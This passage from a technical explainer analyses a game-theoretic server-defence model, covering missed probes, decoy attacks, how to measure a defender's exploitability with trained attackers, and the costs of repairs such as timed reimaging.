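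The count limit does worse because a defender that misses half the probes sees the seventh only after about 14 real ones, when the attacker almost certainly holds the server. The probe clock has a more serious problem because it can leave the attacker in control permanently. Each time a server comes back online, an attacker that keeps probing it has a 7.8% chance of taking it without a visible probe. If the attacker then stops probing, the defender has seen no probes since the reset, and a rule that requires at least one never reimages the server. On average, the defender loses the server for good after about 13 resets.

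Missed probes also weaken the threat to reimage at the first probe. Suppose the attacker values only control and rotates through the ten servers, so that each is back online by the time the attacker returns to it. With a miss rate of 0.5, the attacker sends an average of 1.84 probes to a server before the defender sees one or the attacker takes control. Those probes cost the attacker 0.37 and succeed 7.8% of the time, so the average probing cost per stolen server is about 4.7. At a discount factor of 0.99, the first stolen server is worth nearly 11 to the attacker. The threat stops deterring the attacker once the miss rate reaches roughly 0.3.

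Wellman and Prakash warned that the deterrent depends on detecting probes perfectly. In the later ten-server study, they tested miss rates of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 and found that equilibria in which the defender scares the attacker off became much harder to sustain. In the versions where a player needs at least half the servers to earn much, the only equilibria left were those in which the attacker overran the defender or both fought without either doing well.

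### Measuring how exploitable a defender is

Lanier and colleagues define the exploitability of a pair of strategies as the most that either player could gain by switching to another strategy, so an equilibrium has exploitability zero. For a single defender, one can measure how much better a new attacker does than the attackers the defender was prepared for. The first trained attacker did 21 points better against Probe-Count-or-Period, so that policy is exploitable by at least 21 points.

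A full test of a defender could go as follows.

1. Freeze the defender's policy, including its caps and any random choices.
2. Train a new attacker against it from scratch, several times with different random seeds.
3. Play the best of these attackers in fresh games, because the winner of the training runs may just have been lucky. Record its payoff and the defender's.
4. Add the attacker to the pool and retrain the defender against the new equilibrium mix, as in the double oracle loop.
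5. Repeat until new attackers gain no more than the variation between runs.
6. Do all this for several miss rates and for attackers with different limits on how often they can probe.

Step 3 records both players' payoffs because the server game is not zero-sum. An attacker that maximises its own payoff may not do the most damage to the defender. Training a second attacker to minimise the defender's payoff would show the worst case.

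The attacker also needs enough memory to find the weakness. Eghtesad and colleagues give their attacker one clock, the time since its last probe, which is enough to learn decoys. To learn a reset schedule, a test attacker should also have the time since the server last came back online.

Step 6 matters because a rule can do well at one probing rate and badly at another. The table shows how often each of three defenders controls a single server when attacker A probes at different rates and stops probing after a takeover. All three defenders use rules tuned for a probing rate of 0.1 per step.

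| Defender reimages | Rate 0.02 | Rate 0.1 | Every step | Rate 0.1, half the probes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| after 31 steps online | 80% | 72% | 15% | 72% |
| after 11 silent steps | 89% | 72% | 24% | falls towards 0 |
| by probe count and silence | 89% | 74% | 30% | falls towards 0 |

At a rate of 0.1 without missed probes, the three rules are within two points of each other. The timer does badly against the fast attacker, which usually takes the server within six steps and then keeps it for the remaining 25. A defender that knew it faced this attacker could reimage after a single silent step and control the server 41% of the time.

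Testing many conditions takes a lot of computation, but the runs can go in parallel. Eghtesad and colleagues report about 1.5 hours per training run on one processor core. Four miss rates, three speeds and eight seeds would make 96 runs, or about 144 core-hours for each round of attackers.

The loop also has to estimate the payoff of each attacker against each defender, and Lanier and colleagues find that this takes most of the computation when the simulator is slow. With 9 defenders and 8 attackers there are 72 pairs. If the equilibrium uses only two strategies on each side, 30 of these pairs are enough, by their formula, to check that neither player gains by switching within the pool. Their method simulates the pairs that matter most and predicts the rest. In one artificial game it used a third as many simulated games as a full evaluation and reached an equilibrium of about the same quality.

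### What a failed attack proves

A trained attacker's gain is a lower bound on the defender's exploitability. If the attacker gains five points, the defender is exploitable by at least five points, but if it gains nothing, the defender may still have a weakness that the attacker did not find in training.

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measured how far such a bound can fall below the true value. In several games, they fixed one player's policy and trained an opponent against it, using a neural network and a search through possible moves. The search could use the fixed policy to work out which hidden cards that player was likely to hold. In a simplified form of poker, they tested players so simple that their exploitability is known exactly, and compared the trained opponent with an older method that relies on hand-written poker knowledge.

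| Frozen player | Share of its weakness the trained opponent found | Share the hand-written method found |
|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always calls | 69% | 99.1% |
| Plays at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

The hand-written method did so well against the player that always calls because it assumes that opponents call, but it found less than two thirds of the random player's weakness. Neither method was reliable alone, so a test of the server defender should include both trained attackers and hand-written ones, such as one that sends decoys.

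Timbers and colleagues also suggest recording how much training it takes to exploit a player. A strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, but the second is much easier to beat.

The single-server game also allows the training method to be checked against an exact solution. If the defender sees every probe and follows a fixed, deterministic rule, an attacker that knows the rule can work out the defender's summary at every step. Finding the best attack is then an ordinary decision problem with at most about 57,000 states, which a computer can solve exactly. If the training method comes close to that solution, one can trust it somewhat more with ten servers. But if it cannot find the decoys against the rule that reimages after 11 silent steps, its failure to exploit a more complicated defender is only weak evidence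 that the defender is hard to exploit.

The double oracle loop also loses its guarantee of reaching an equilibrium when replies are learned, but exact replies are infeasible to compute in a large network game, as *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* notes. The error bounds of Lanier and colleagues don't restore the guarantee, because they cover only errors in estimating payoffs for strategies already in the pool. On their two cyber-defence simulators, with pools of six or seven strategies per player, an exploitability of zero means that neither player can do better by switching to another strategy in the pool.

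### Repairs and what they cost

The defender can limit the damage from decoys and missed probes by keeping its probe-based rule and also reimaging any server that has been online for 100 steps. This limit depends only on the defender's own actions, so an attacker that disguises a takeover holds the server for at most 100 steps at a time. If nobody attacks, each server is offline for 7 steps out of every 107, which lowers the defender's payoff by about 0.7 points out of 98.2. A limit of 50 steps would lower it by about 1.5 points.

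A timer can also deter an attacker that values only control, but it lowers the defender's payoff more. If every server goes offline after 13 steps online, the attacker's payoff from starting an attack is negative, even if it probes as fast as it can. But then 35% of the servers are offline at any time, and the defender earns about 90 instead of 98.2. If the defender sees every probe, reimaging at the first one deters the same attacker without lowering the defender's payoff.

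Jones and colleagues find a similar all-or-nothing pattern in their game, where the defender has two moves. The first takes the resource back. The second costs more but also erases what the attacker has learned. When the defender wants to drive the attacker out, the best policy can jump from never using the second move to using it as often as possible. A defender that tests only small changes to its timer might miss this jump.

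The defender could also check directly who controls a server. Wellman and Prakash mention a version of FlipIt by Pham and Cid in which a player can give up some of its payoff to find out whether its resource is compromised. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest a similar option, such as a login screen that shows when someone last used the account, which helps only if the user reads it.

Checking who controls the server could avoid many unnecessary reimages. Under the best rule based on the probe count and clock, 70% of the reimages against attacker A are of a server that the defender still controls. Seeing every takeover would raise the defender's share from 73.7% to 89%. Decoys would not fool the check, because it does not rely on probes. But it would have to run from outside the server, since an attacker that controls a machine can falsify what the machine reports about itself.
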